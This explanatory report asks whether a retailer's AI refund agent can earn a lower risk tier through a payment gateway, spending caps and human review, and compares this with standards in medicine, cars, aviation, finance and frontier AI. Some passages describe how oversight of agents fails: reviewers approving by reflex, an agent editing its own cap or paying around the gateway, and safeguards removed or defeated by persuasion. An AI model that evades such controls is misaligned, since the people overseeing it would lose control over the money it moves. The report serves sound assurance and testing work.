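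In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It is unclear how strong this effect is for payment approvals, but Citigroup's warning windows suggest how people get into the habit of missing errors. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the warnings were a weak control because traders could easily click through them.

Adding more people did not help Citigroup either. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it escalated none of 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the trade, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

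Time pressure also leads reviewers to approve refunds routinely. Spending two minutes on each of the agent's 100,000 refunds would take staff about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time employees. Ten seconds each would take 280 hours, but nobody can open the order and the carrier's tracking page that quickly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would reject a claim that people supervise an agent if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance".

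A log can give grounds for that suspicion but not proof, because an experienced reviewer may be both fast and careful. As with the gateway, the retailer can measure the miss rate only on requests that it knows are bad. Staff outside the supervisor's team can write requests that resemble the agent's real errors and mix them into the supervisor's normal work, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays that their screeners examine. The payment system recognizes these requests by a marker that the supervisor cannot see, and does not pay them.

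If the retailer inserts 60 bad requests over a year and the supervisor refuses 45, the observed miss rate is 25%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%. A 25% miss rate is a risk reduction factor of 4, well below the maximum of 10 that the British fuel storage guidance allows for an operator's response to an alarm. The retailer should also count how many good refund requests the supervisor refuses.

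The test itself probably makes the supervisor more alert, because adding 60 bad requests to the 50 real ones more than doubles the share of bad requests, and because the supervisor knows that someone is checking. The result may therefore be too optimistic for a period without tests. The simplest solution is to keep inserting test requests permanently, which keeps the measurement accurate and may also keep the supervisor alert.

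If the miss rate stays high, sending the supervisor fewer refunds would probably help the retailer more than adding a second supervisor who knows the first has already looked. Fixed rules can handle the clear cases. For the rest, the screen should prompt the supervisor to enter the delivery status from the carrier's record before deciding, and it should have no button for approving several refunds at once.

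## Should the tier be set before or after controls are counted?

Suppose the retailer's validator is sound, so the residual risk from refunds is low. This justifies a lower tier only if tiers are meant to measure residual risk, and risk schemes differ on whether they are.

### The case for counting controls

One argument for counting controls before setting the tier is that reviewers have limited time and should examine the most dangerous agents first. Suppose the retailer can afford four outside examinations a year and has twelve agents that can move money. Eleven issue refunds behind the gateway. The twelfth pays supplier invoices of up to $50,000 with no check on the payee. If all twelve are in the top tier and are examined in rotation, the invoice agent could wait three years for its examination. If controls count, the other eleven move to a lower tier and the invoice agent is examined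 first.

Another argument is that teams build better controls if they get something in return. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a "risk budget" for advanced AI systems. A company would know roughly how much risk each safeguard removes and what it costs, and would add safeguards until the system fell into an acceptable tier. Caputo and colleagues think this might drive innovation, because a company that found a cheaper or more effective safeguard could release its systems more easily. Under Recursive Governance, by contrast, the retailer's score stays at 30.2 whether or not the team pays for a gateway.

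The weakest of the three arguments for counting controls is that every payment agent would otherwise end up in the top tier, and the tiers would stop being useful. A rating made before controls are counted can still separate an agent whose credential permits only refunds against existing charges from one whose credential can send any sum to any card. It can also separate agents by how much harm their mistakes could do, which is mostly how the Cloud Security Alliance arrived at "medium" for its refund chatbot.

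### The case against

When controls lapse, the tier usually doesn't change. A tier based on Citigroup's old suspension threshold would have been wrong for more than two years before anyone reviewed the change.

The team that wants the lower tier also tends to describe the control. This is hard to avoid because that team knows the gateway best, but it also has a launch date to meet. Caputo and colleagues expect competition to push AI companies to cut corners on risk management, especially with their most advanced systems, which are also the riskiest. They think outside auditors and government mandates would help but not solve the problem.

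The most serious objection is that a lower tier can remove the scrutiny that would have revealed a failed control. Suppose a fault silently disables the gateway's rules about once in ten years, and the top tier requires a test every quarter but the middle tier only one a year. On average, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests, so the gateway is out of action about 1.25% of the time in the top tier and 5% in the middle tier. At 5%, the outages alone let through about as many bad refunds as the 5% miss rate the retailer assumed for a working gateway, so moving the agent down has weakened the control that justified the move.

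This problem can be partly solved by tying the gateway's tests to the harm the gateway prevents instead of to the agent's tier. The hourly $201 test request would reveal a missing refund cap within an hour, whatever the agent's tier. But it only finds the failure that someone thought to test for. An outside examiner might notice a problem that the test would miss, such as the agent having acquired a second way to pay.

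Even those who would count safeguards set conditions. Caputo and colleagues write that an extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier despite its safeguards if attackers can remove or circumvent them. They also want safety buffers, larger for higher tiers, so that measurement error does not put a borderline system in too low a tier. For the retailer, this would mean no credit for a cap the agent can edit and only cautious credit for one it can't.

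### Recording both ratings

A common compromise is to record both ratings and use them for different decisions. Inherent risk determines how deeply reviewers examine the agent, and residual risk determines whether the organisation may deploy it. The refund agent would get the full examination because of what its credential allows it to do. If the examination showed that the gateway and caps work, the retailer could let the agent issue refunds without a person approving each one.

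This order is also practical. The retailer cannot know that the residual risk is low until somebody has examined the gateway, so the depth of that examination cannot depend on its result.

Recording both ratings gives the critics what they want on review depth. The team still gets permission to deploy and perhaps higher limits because of its gateway, but it does not avoid the outside examination, which was usually the reason for seeking a lower tier. The compromise fails if people ignore one of the ratings, and a committee that sees "inherent: high, residual: low" in a long list will be tempted to read only the second.

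*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes an agent on separate axes, including its autonomy and its "control envelope". An agent that acts without approval at the time of the action is in the highest autonomy tier, T4, whose definition already assumes that software blocks any action outside the agent's limits. The refund agent would therefore be in T4 even with a good gateway. A better gateway would strengthen the evidence about the agent's controls without making the agent look less autonomous.

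### Medical software: two rules for the same device

Both positions exist in the regulation of medical devices, and the same product can be subject to both.

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, has three safety classes. Software is in class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, in class B if the worst outcome is a less serious injury, and in class A if it cannot lead to an unacceptable risk. Class B adds requirements such as architectural design and verification of each software unit, and class C adds detailed design.

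The standard allows a manufacturer to lower the class by adding a risk control outside the software. The original 2006 edition accepted only hardware controls. A 2015 amendment extended this to external controls in general, which can include an independent software system or a health care procedure. Controls inside the software being classified do not count.

Infusion pump software that could deliver a fatal overdose is in class C. If the manufacturer adds a separate mechanical valve that restricts the flow, and the worst remaining outcome is a minor injury, the software can move to class B. This is the closest precedent for the retailer's argument, with the valve corresponding to the gateway.

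The precedent requires the manufacturer to assume that the software will fail, however rare it believes failures to be. For the refund agent, this means assuming that every request is bad and calculating what the gateway and the caps would still let through. The classification would then depend on the worst-case loss, not on a miss rate. The 2006 edition also classified any software that implements a risk control by the hazard it controls. A manufacturer that replaced the valve with a second program could relax the work on the first, but would have to develop the second to the standard required for the overdose hazard.

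The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the opposite approach. Its 2023 guidance on what manufacturers should submit about device software sets two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced. A device needs the enhanced level if a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury, and the manufacturer assesses that risk before applying any risk controls. With or without the valve, the infusion pump therefore needs enhanced documentation, which includes the software design specification and the results of unit and integration tests.

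The two rules can coexist because the IEC 62304 class determines how much work the manufacturer does when it develops the software, while the FDA's level determines how much documentation an outside reviewer sees. If a regulator let controls reduce the documentation, it would have less evidence for checking those controls.

An AI tier usually determines both how much work a company does internally and whether a third party examines the system. Moving from tier 3 to tier 2 of the TrustX framework, for example, can reduce the internal work and remove the outside examination. A retailer that followed medical practice would decide the two separately. It might use the gateway as grounds for less paperwork about the agent's refund decisions, but it would still show a third party the whole system.

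### Cars: splitting a requirement without shrinking it

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses both approaches in sequence. It rates hazards on a scale of automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least demanding, to D. Below A is "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers first rate a hazard without counting the safety mechanisms inside the system under review. They may then split the resulting requirement between two parts of the design, each of which can have a lower level than the original.

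The standard's accompanying guidance works through such a case. A driver presses a switch to operate a powered comfort feature, which we can imagine as a van's sliding door. The feature is harmless when the van is stationary but dangerous above 15 km/h.

1. **Rate the hazard.** The engineers assign ASIL C to the door opening at speed. In the first design, a single control unit reads the driver's switch and the vehicle's speed and then powers the motor, so the whole requirement falls on that unit.
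2. **Add a second element.** They put a safety switch in the power line to the motor. It cuts the power whenever the speed is above 15 km/h, regardless of what the control unit does.
3. **Give each element its own requirement.** The control unit must not power the motor at speed, and the safety switch must not let power through at speed. Either requirement must be enough to prevent the hazard by itself.
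4. **Choose a permitted split.** For an ASIL C requirement, one element can take B and the other A, or one can take C and the other QM.
5. **Show that the elements are sufficiently independent.** The engineers look for failures that could affect both, such as a shared power supply. If they cannot show independence, both elements go back to ASIL C.

Splitting a requirement does not reduce the total. If A counts as one, B as two, C as three and D as four, every permitted split adds up to at least the original level. ASIL C can be split into 2 + 1 or 3 + 0, and ASIL D into 3 + 1, 2 + 2 or 4 + 0. Engineers use the sum as a memory aid, not as a measure of probability. The original level stays attached to each element, as in "B(C)", and still governs the tests run when the elements are integrated. The target for random hardware failures does not change either.

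The control unit and the safety switch both depend on the speed signal, so whatever produces that signal has no independent backup and stays at ASIL C. In the retailer's system, the agent and the policy engine likewise both read the order record, so the split can reduce the demands on the agent but not on that record.

The standard also covers designs in which one element performs the function and the other only guards against its errors. The guard should then take the higher level. With a split of C and QM, the safety switch would carry the full requirement and the control unit would need only ordinary quality management. For the retailer, the equivalent is to examine the agent lightly and give the gateway the scrutiny the agent would have had. The usual argument for a lower tier leaves out this scrutiny of the gateway.

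The third step limits the exchange further. The gateway can prevent refunds to the wrong card by itself, so the retailer could split that requirement between the gateway and the agent. But the agent alone would have to meet the requirement to prevent refunds for parcels that arrived, at the original level, because the gateway cannot prevent those.

### Aircraft, and levels that controls cannot go below

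Civil aviation has a comparable rule in ARP4754, a set of development guidelines from the engineering society SAE. Its development assurance levels run from A, the most demanding, to E. If an error in a single function could cause a catastrophic failure, that function needs level A. If the failure requires errors in at least two independent functions, the developer can either keep one function at level A and assign lower levels to the others, or assign level B to two of them.

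Neither option allows a function that contributes to a catastrophic failure to fall below level C. In aviation, such a function must therefore still be developed with some rigour however good the other functions are, whereas a car's control unit can drop to QM if its guard is good enough. To be independent, the functions should also have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement does not affect both, and the hardware or software that implements them should be developed in ways that make a common error unlikely. A gateway and an agent built by different firms could meet the second condition but fail the first if both follow the same mistaken refund policy.

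A recent framework for AI agents also has a minimum of this kind. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, wrote it for agents that help to develop drugs and run clinical trials. The score is:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The base risk, A, ranges from 1 to 10 and rises with the agent's autonomy. Reversibility and transparency each multiply it by between 1 and 1.5, and patient impact multiplies it by up to 3. Scores below 5 are low, from 5 moderate, from 10 high, from 20 very high and above 35 critical. The risk before controls determines the depth of validation, and the organisation can assess residual risk afterwards. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that validators have to test, not as a reason to give the agent a lower initial rating.

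They then apply a "patient floor rule". An agent whose work has implications for patients' eligibility is at least high risk. One involved in direct patient care or a safety-critical action is at least very high risk, and critical if its base risk is 7 or more. An agent that only looks up eligibility information might score 1 × 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, which would be low, but the floor raises it to high.

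Controls cannot lower the floor, because it depends on the possible effect on patients and, for the critical class, on the base risk. Burugupalli and colleagues introduced it so that apparently low autonomy or a lot of human oversight would not lead people to underestimate the risk. They also want the base risk to reflect everything the agent could plausibly reach if its controls failed or someone compromised the agent. Base risk in this sense is close to raw capability, so a validator cannot lower it.

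Above the floor, controls still affect the score. One of the framework's examples is an agent that plans and runs epidemiological analyses. Its base risk is 8, and its indirect effect on patients adds a multiplier of 1.25. Burugupalli and colleagues gave it a 1 for reversibility because people can review, reject and rerun its results, and a 1 for transparency because it keeps a complete record of its work. Its score is 10, just high enough to be high risk. With the worst values for reversibility and transparency, the score would be 22.5, or very high risk. Review and logging thus lower the agent's risk by one class, and the floor does not apply because the effect on patients is indirect. The values are illustrative, and organisations can change them.

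Burugupalli and colleagues suggest that other fields could replace the patient multiplier with one for their own worst consequences, such as errors in a company's financial reporting. A payment version might set a minimum tier based on the most money an agent's credential could send in a day with the caps switched off. The gateway could then lower the refund agent's tier, but not below that minimum.

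### What financial authorities have decided

Financial regulators mostly rate a system before counting its controls, though few of their documents were written with payment agents in mind. The American guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), dates from April 2026. Britain's equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, was published in 2023 and took effect in May 2024. Canada's banking supervisor issued the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The Singapore guidelines are final but not yet in force. The EU AI Act applies to companies in general.

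*Super Intelligence* (2026) is the most recent American document, a framework for national bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), dated 4 November. "Super intelligence" here is the US government's new name for all artificial intelligence.

| Document | What determines the rating | Before or after controls? | Does it cover a payment agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | The model's inherent risk, exposure, purpose and use | Before | No, it excludes generative and agentic AI |
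| SS1/23 (Britain) | How much the model matters and how complex it is | Before | Only at certain banks, and if the agent counts as a model |
| E-23 (Canada) | Importance, complexity, autonomy, data and effect on customers | Before, judging by these factors | Probably, since it includes AI models |
| Singapore guidelines, as proposed | Impact, complexity and reliance | Both | Yes, at financial institutions |
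| EU AI Act | The use of the system | Before | Rarely, since payments are not a listed use |
| OCC framework (US) | Consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight | Mostly before, but oversight counts | Yes, at national banks |

Under SR 26-2, controls can let a bank start using a model sooner, but they do not lower its risk rating. The guidance does not list them among the factors that determine a model's risk. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a bank may urgently need a model before it can be validated. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. A retailer could similarly start with a very low daily cap while the outside examination is still under way.

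American regulators have begun to fill the gap left by the exclusion of agents. In April, the agencies announced plans for a formal request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published examination questions and risk tiers.

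In the OCC's framework, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This approach rates an agent by what it can do before controls are counted, so a payment agent rates poorly even if its technology is simple. But the OCC also counts the degree of human oversight, so a bank whose staff approve each payment might justify a lower rating. The case for an automated gateway is weaker, although Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility and the scope of the agent's permissions among the factors. A bank could argue that a hard limit narrows those permissions. The framework would not settle the argument, because it guides examiners and sets no enforceable requirements for banks.

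When British banks rate a model's complexity, SS1/23 asks them to consider factors that affect its inherent risk, such as data quality and the choice of method. For AI, they may also consider how well people can interpret the model. SS1/23 covers restrictions on a model's use and adjustments to its output under a separate principle on mitigating risk. It also asks banks to consider applying parts of the framework to important rule-based methods that are not strictly models. A bank could therefore end up reviewing its payment validator under the same principles as the system the validator checks.

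Singapore's SAFR white paper deals with single actions and does not assign tiers.

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its use is on a list. The list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy and setting prices for life and health insurance. An agent that decides on consumer loans is therefore high-risk even if a validator caps every loan at €1,000. The refund agent is normally not high-risk, even without a validator. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not to prevent a retailer's losses from bad refunds.

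Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm. The conditions concern the system's task, such as performing a narrow procedural step, improving something a person has already finished, looking for patterns in past decisions, or preparing material for an assessment. The lender's agent could be exempt if it only checks that applicants have filled in every field, but if it decides who gets a loan, a later checkpoint does not make that decision a narrow procedural task. Under the condition on patterns, the system must not replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt.

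The Act classifies a system before it takes controls into account. The provider of a high-risk system must then manage its risks and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act therefore uses the two-rating compromise, since the system's use determines the obligations and the residual risk determines whether the provider has met them.

### Frontier developers

Companies that build the most advanced AI models face the same question about their own systems. The best-known case is OpenAI, which changed its method. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, recorded two risk scores for each model, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, so a model with dangerous capabilities could qualify if safeguards lowered its score enough.

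The April 2025 version replaced the two scores with separate judgements about capability and safeguards. OpenAI tests whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A High-capability model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical-capability model also needs them during development. Good safeguards allow a High-capability model to be deployed but don't change its classification. The next reviewer therefore starts from the model's capability and reassesses the safeguards, instead of relying on a "medium" score whose origin is hard to trace.

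Google DeepMind's framework is structured similarly. It defines critical capability levels, and when a model reaches one, the company assesses whether its mitigations reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's policy also sets capability thresholds, and since a revision in early 2026 the company has published risk reports that consider capabilities and safeguards together. All three keep a record of what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

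Caputo and colleagues think that capability thresholds are popular partly because they are simple to test and avoid the uncertainty of estimating the likelihood and severity of harm. But they note that a model can be strong in one area and weak in another, and that a test establishes only the minimum a model can do. They would prefer to base tiers on expected harm wherever it can be estimated, with capability tests as one input.

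Payment agents are one of the easier cases for such estimates. Nobody can reliably estimate the maximum harm from a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and persuasion can defeat safeguards such as training a model to refuse. But a retailer can calculate the most its refund agent could pay out in five days, and persuading the agent does not raise that limit. The frontier frameworks are therefore good evidence for keeping the two judgements separate, but they give less reason to ignore a hard limit when judging the money at risk.

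The estimate gets harder if the validator is another AI agent. Liu and colleagues assign a system with several agents the highest tier of any agent in it. A retailer that adds an AI reviewer with access to regulated customer data could put the whole system in the top tier, even if the refund agent alone had qualified for a lower one.

The frontier frameworks leave a conflict of interest unresolved, because the developer that wants to release the model usually also decides whether its safeguards are adequate, sometimes with advice from outside testers. Assessing capability separately from safeguards at least lets outsiders see which judgement to challenge. If OpenAI reported only "medium after safeguards", a critic could not tell whether the model was weak or the safeguards were strong.

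## What must be shown for a lower tier, and when does it lapse?

An organisation that lowers an agent's tier because of a validator is making a claim about that particular agent, that validator and how they are connected. Other people can check the claim only if it is specific enough for a test to disprove it. The claim may stop being true when the agent, the validator or the connection between them changes.

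### The four parts of an Agent Reliability Profile

The most detailed template for such a claim is in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026. Its lead author is Mike Hsu, who used to run the OCC and now works with MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks. A profile covers one deployed agent, with its particular model, tools, credentials and settings. It states that the agent works reliably inside a boundary with four parts, which for the refund agent might look like this:

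| Part | What it records | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much the agent does without a person, and what takes over when it cannot continue | Issues refunds without approval; staff handle refused requests |
| Domain | The use case, data, customers, country and cost of failure | Returns and missing parcels on the retailer's own orders |
| Actions | What the agent may do and, listed separately, what it may not do | May read orders, update customer records, write to customers and refund the original card; may not pay another card, issue store credit or create other agents |
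| Control envelope | The safeguards around the agent | The gateway, both caps, a log of every request, a separate credential for the settings |

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading data is the first class, and moving funds is the ninth, which they rate irreversible. The retailer's refunds belong in the ninth class because the draft gives "payment execution" as an example of moving funds. The retailer might prefer the eighth class, which is only partly irreversible and includes trades within a cancellation window. It can sometimes cancel a refund in the first few hours, but staff will rarely notice a bad refund that quickly. The amount does not affect the class, so a $40 refund and a $50,000 wire transfer are both in the ninth, whatever caps apply.

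A profile also has floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions for the agent. If the agent fails a safety floor, the company cannot issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance is. For an agent that reviews possible money laundering, one floor is that it never invents facts in its reports. For the refund agent, a floor could be that no test refund reaches a different card. The agent would fail if even one did, even if it handled 99% of complaints well.

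### Three levels of evidence

At level 1, "asserted", software compiles the profile from the company's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it without anyone running the agent. Even this can reveal contradictions. The refund agent's profile prohibits payments to another card, but the agent's credential would allow them, so the owner has to replace the credential or record the conflict.

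At level 2, "validated", the company tests the agent in its own environment. At level 3, "verified", a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests and signs the report. Hsu and colleagues have not settled who would qualify. Some testing services already exist, such as the Responsible AI Institute's lab for testing whether agents stay within defined boundaries.

The four parts can reach different levels, and the profile's overall level is the lowest of them. If the retailer pays an outside firm to test the gateway and the caps, the control envelope reaches level 3. But if the retailer has only its own documents to support the list of actions, the whole profile is at level 1. The same rule makes sense for a tier, because the retailer needs all five premises to justify a lower one.

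Each profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it. The list normally includes a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, and any model change that could alter the tested behaviour. In two of the draft's worked examples, a profile lasts at most a month.

### A control can be real and still not be enough

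A profile records which controls a company has chosen and whether they work as documented, but Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the company and its regulators. An assessor could therefore verify that a $1 million daily cap works, and the refund agent would have a level 3 profile even though a cap that high gives almost no protection against large losses.

The draft suggests that supervisors could use profiles to sort agents by risk, but it does not specify which controls earn a lower tier. Its example of a payments agent does not show this either, because the bank prohibits the agent from moving funds.

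*R-BED* links evidence about controls to a tier, but the tier only determines how intensively a system is monitored. Tier 1 is the most intensive. A system that could do serious harm belongs there if its controls are unproven, its evidence is out of date or staff might detect harm too late. Once the company has dealt with all three problems, the system moves to tier 2, where *R-BED* suggests testing the controls quarterly instead of monthly. If the harm could be severe or irreversible, the system can never go below tier 2. Good controls do not change the rating of the possible harm. These rules are one researcher's proposal, and nobody has tested whether they work.

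### A one-page tier decision

If the retailer's policy lets controls affect the tier, its decision could fit on one page. The first half states what the retailer is approving:

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Decision | Move from the top tier to the middle tier for six months; the inherent rating stays "high" |
| Scope | The current model version and tools, one credential, returns and missing parcels only |
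| Largest tolerable loss | $75,000 from one fraud, which is five days at the daily cap |
| Known gap | About 400 false claims a year, worth $16,000, that no check would stop |
| Other risks | A separate review of the agent's access to customer records must also support the middle tier |
| Approved by | The head of risk, who is not responsible for how fast customers get refunds |

The second half covers the five premises:

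| Premise | Evidence | Who supplies it | Test that could prove it false | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The validator sees every payment | A list of all tools that can give away money or credit; a daily match of money paid out against refunds approved | Finance team | Ask the agent for a gift card or a discount code | A new payment tool, or an unexplained difference in the daily match |
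| It catches the errors that matter | The agent's past bad requests, sorted by which check stops them | Internal audit | Simulate a theft of $3,500 a day and see whether staff notice within five days | A model update, or a new type of product or refund |
| It does not fail together with the agent | The original source of every field the validator reads; results from planted faults | A tester outside the agent's team | Put a wrong price in a test order and let the agent request the refund | A model update, or a new data source that both systems read |
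| The agent cannot alter or avoid it | A list of permissions taken from the live systems | Security team | Use the agent's credential to try to raise the cap or pay around the gateway | A second agent sharing the credential, or the agent's team taking control of the validator |
| It stays in place | Logs of the hourly $201 test request and of all rule changes | Finance team and the gateway company | Switch off the cap in a test copy and see whether the alarm sounds and the agent stops | A raised limit, a gateway change, or a missed or failed hourly test |

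Unlike the PCI DSS worksheet, this page lists the events that would cancel it. The retailer should also decide what counts as a pass before testing, because a disappointing result may otherwise start to look acceptable.

*R-BED* illustrates this with an invented refund agent. The agent's team requires evidence that a server-side check lets through at most 10% of refunds above the limit. None of the first 25 forced attempts succeeds, but the upper bound on the rate let through is 13.7%, so the claim remains "unresolved". The team adds another control, and an independent reviewer makes 60 attempts. None succeeds, so the upper bound falls to 6.0% and the claim passes. (Both bounds are slightly higher than the 3/n rule gives because *R-BED* uses a stricter interval.) Even then, the agent may only run a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because nobody has shown that the controls stop every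 unauthorised refund under realistic conditions.

A tester checking the $200 cap would learn little more from sixty requests for $201 than from one. They would learn more by trying another currency, a negative amount, or a large refund split into two halves sent at the same time.

### What happens after a change

A change need not cancel the whole page. In *R-BED*, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how strongly. If the evidence depends critically on the model, someone must repeat the test after a minor model update, and a major update invalidates the evidence. A claim that has lost its evidence goes back to "unresolved", which does not count as safe.

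If the refund agent gets a new model, the $201 test remains valid, because the policy engine blocks that request whichever model sends it. The evidence for the second and third premises lapses, because the new model will make different mistakes and may be misled by different records. Adding a second agent that shares the credential does not change the gateway's refund rules, but it could change the worst case. If the policy engine keeps a separate daily total for each agent, the two can pay out $30,000 a day, and the five-day loss doubles to $150,000.

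Small changes are harder to deal with, because twenty edits to the agent's instructions may each be too minor to trigger a test but together produce a very different agent. *R-BED* leaves each organisation to set its own limit on accumulated changes, and Hsu and colleagues list which changes need a full evaluation as an open question. An expiry date is a crude safeguard, but it catches changes that nobody thought to report.

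The evidence can also stop applying even when neither the agent nor the validator has changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that was evaluated in normal markets and is still trading during a severe disruption. The same could happen to the retailer's evidence if the retailer started selling $900 phones, or if a method for faking missing parcels spread online.

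Someone has to notice these events and act on them, but a risk committee may meet only once a quarter. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes mapping everything an agent depends on and running automatic checks after any change to a model, data source, permission or tool. The checks are meant to catch operational failures early, but they cannot prove that the agent's decisions are right.

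Shajari goes further and has software reduce an agent's authority as soon as the evidence for it no longer applies, then restore it when new evidence arrives. Each change in authority gets a new version number. Just before a queued action takes effect, the system refuses it if it carries an old number. Shajari has tested this only on trading scenarios with a simulated broker.

The retailer could build a simple version in which the policy engine lowers the daily cap from $15,000 to $5,000 after a model update, until someone has repeated the tests. At $40 per refund, the agent could still issue 125 of the day's 274 refunds, and staff would handle the rest. The engine would also have to recheck any refund approved under the old cap but not yet paid.

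### Validators that deserve the least credit

*R-BED* has four levels of assurance for a control:

1. The control exists.
2. Someone has reviewed its design, including whether the model has a way around it and whether it fails safely.
3. Tests show that it meets a standard set in advance.
4. An independent party has verified those tests.

If the possible harm is serious, a company may count the control in its risk argument only from the third level.

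A gateway that has handled payments for ten years but has never received deliberately bad refund requests is at the second level at best. The same is true of a human approver whom nobody has tested with planted errors, and of an untested language model that reviews the agent's reasons.

A validator also deserves little credit if an outside company runs it and provides no evidence that it works. In a tier decision, the cautious assumption is that such a validator misses every kind of bad payment the retailer has not seen it refuse. The retailer could still count its own caps toward a lower tier, because it can test them itself.

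### What to ask an outside gateway company

The retailer usually can't inspect the gateway's code, but PCI DSS entitles it to some documents. According to PCI SSC's *What evidence is a TPSP expected to provide to customers* (a TPSP is a third-party service provider), a customer can ask for the provider's attestation of compliance, which should cover the services the customer uses. It can also ask for the relevant parts of the assessor's report and a list of which requirements each side is responsible for. A provider without an attestation should supply specific evidence for each applicable requirement. PCI SSC does not consider a limited self-assessment, of the kind merchants fill in, to be sufficient evidence from a provider.

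All this is evidence that the gateway protects card data. It does not establish that the gateway refuses a $60 refund on a $40 shirt, so the retailer needs to ask other questions:

- Which refund rules apply to our account, and who at either company can change them?
- If one of your checks is not working, do you refuse the refund or pay it?
- How many deliberately bad refunds has anyone sent through the gateway, of what kinds, and how many did it pay?
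- Who ran those tests, and on which version?
- How much notice will we get before you change a rule?

MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) argues that evidence is more credible if the seller did not produce it, and that results should state the version tested and how long they remain valid. MLCommons runs such evaluations, so it stands to gain from demand for them, but the advice is sound.

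The retailer should also run its own tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that a company does not rely solely on its providers' audits. For example, the retailer can request a refund one dollar above the original charge, or a refund to a second card that it owns. It should repeat a few of these tests on the live system with small sums, because a gateway's test environment may have different rules.

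These results hold only until the gateway changes, and the retailer may not hear about a change. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* warns that a vendor can change a tool or its response format, and that the effect may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. It found that the institutions that coped best assumed any outside service could change without notice. The retailer could therefore repeat its gateway tests weekly and ask for a contract that requires notice of rule changes.

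### When the proof costs more than the higher tier

Producing this evidence may cost more than staying in the top tier. Suppose, with invented figures, that the top tier costs the retailer $50,000 a year more than the middle tier. Testing the gateway and the caps costs $20,000, testing the agent behind them costs $10,000, and each model update requires $8,000 of new tests. The first year's evidence costs $38,000 with one update, so the middle tier saves money, but $62,000 with four, so the retailer would do better to stay in the top tier.

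The result changes if several agents share a gateway. For eleven refund agents with four updates each, the retailer tests the gateway once and pays $482,000 in total, compared with $550,000 for keeping them all in the top tier. Hsu and colleagues propose a similar saving for companies that build many agents on one platform, where an assessor verifies the platform once and each agent's profile relies on that result. If the platform's claim fails, every one of those profiles fails too. Likewise, if the retailer's gateway failed, all eleven agents would return to the top tier on the same day, and the retailer's reviewers might not be able to handle them.

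The objection is weaker if the retailer would test the gateway anyway, as a company that refunds $4 million a year probably should. The lower tier then adds only the cost of testing the agent, which is $42,000 even with four updates. The top tier's examination may also provide much of the evidence. A new agent could spend its first year in the top tier, and the retailer could use the examination results to apply for a lower one.

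There is little real data on these costs. Hsu and colleagues plan to measure them as institutions produce their first profiles, and would consider stopping if the profiles proved expensive or useless for decisions. MLCommons thinks realistic test environments are too expensive for any one company to build efficiently.

The higher tier is most likely to be cheaper for a single agent whose model changes often, or whose validator is a language model that needs hundreds of labelled cases to test. It may also be cheaper if the gateway company answers none of the retailer's questions. The retailer's third option is to give the agent less power. A credential that permits only refunds against existing charges might take a day to set up and would leave the retailer with less to prove about the gateway.
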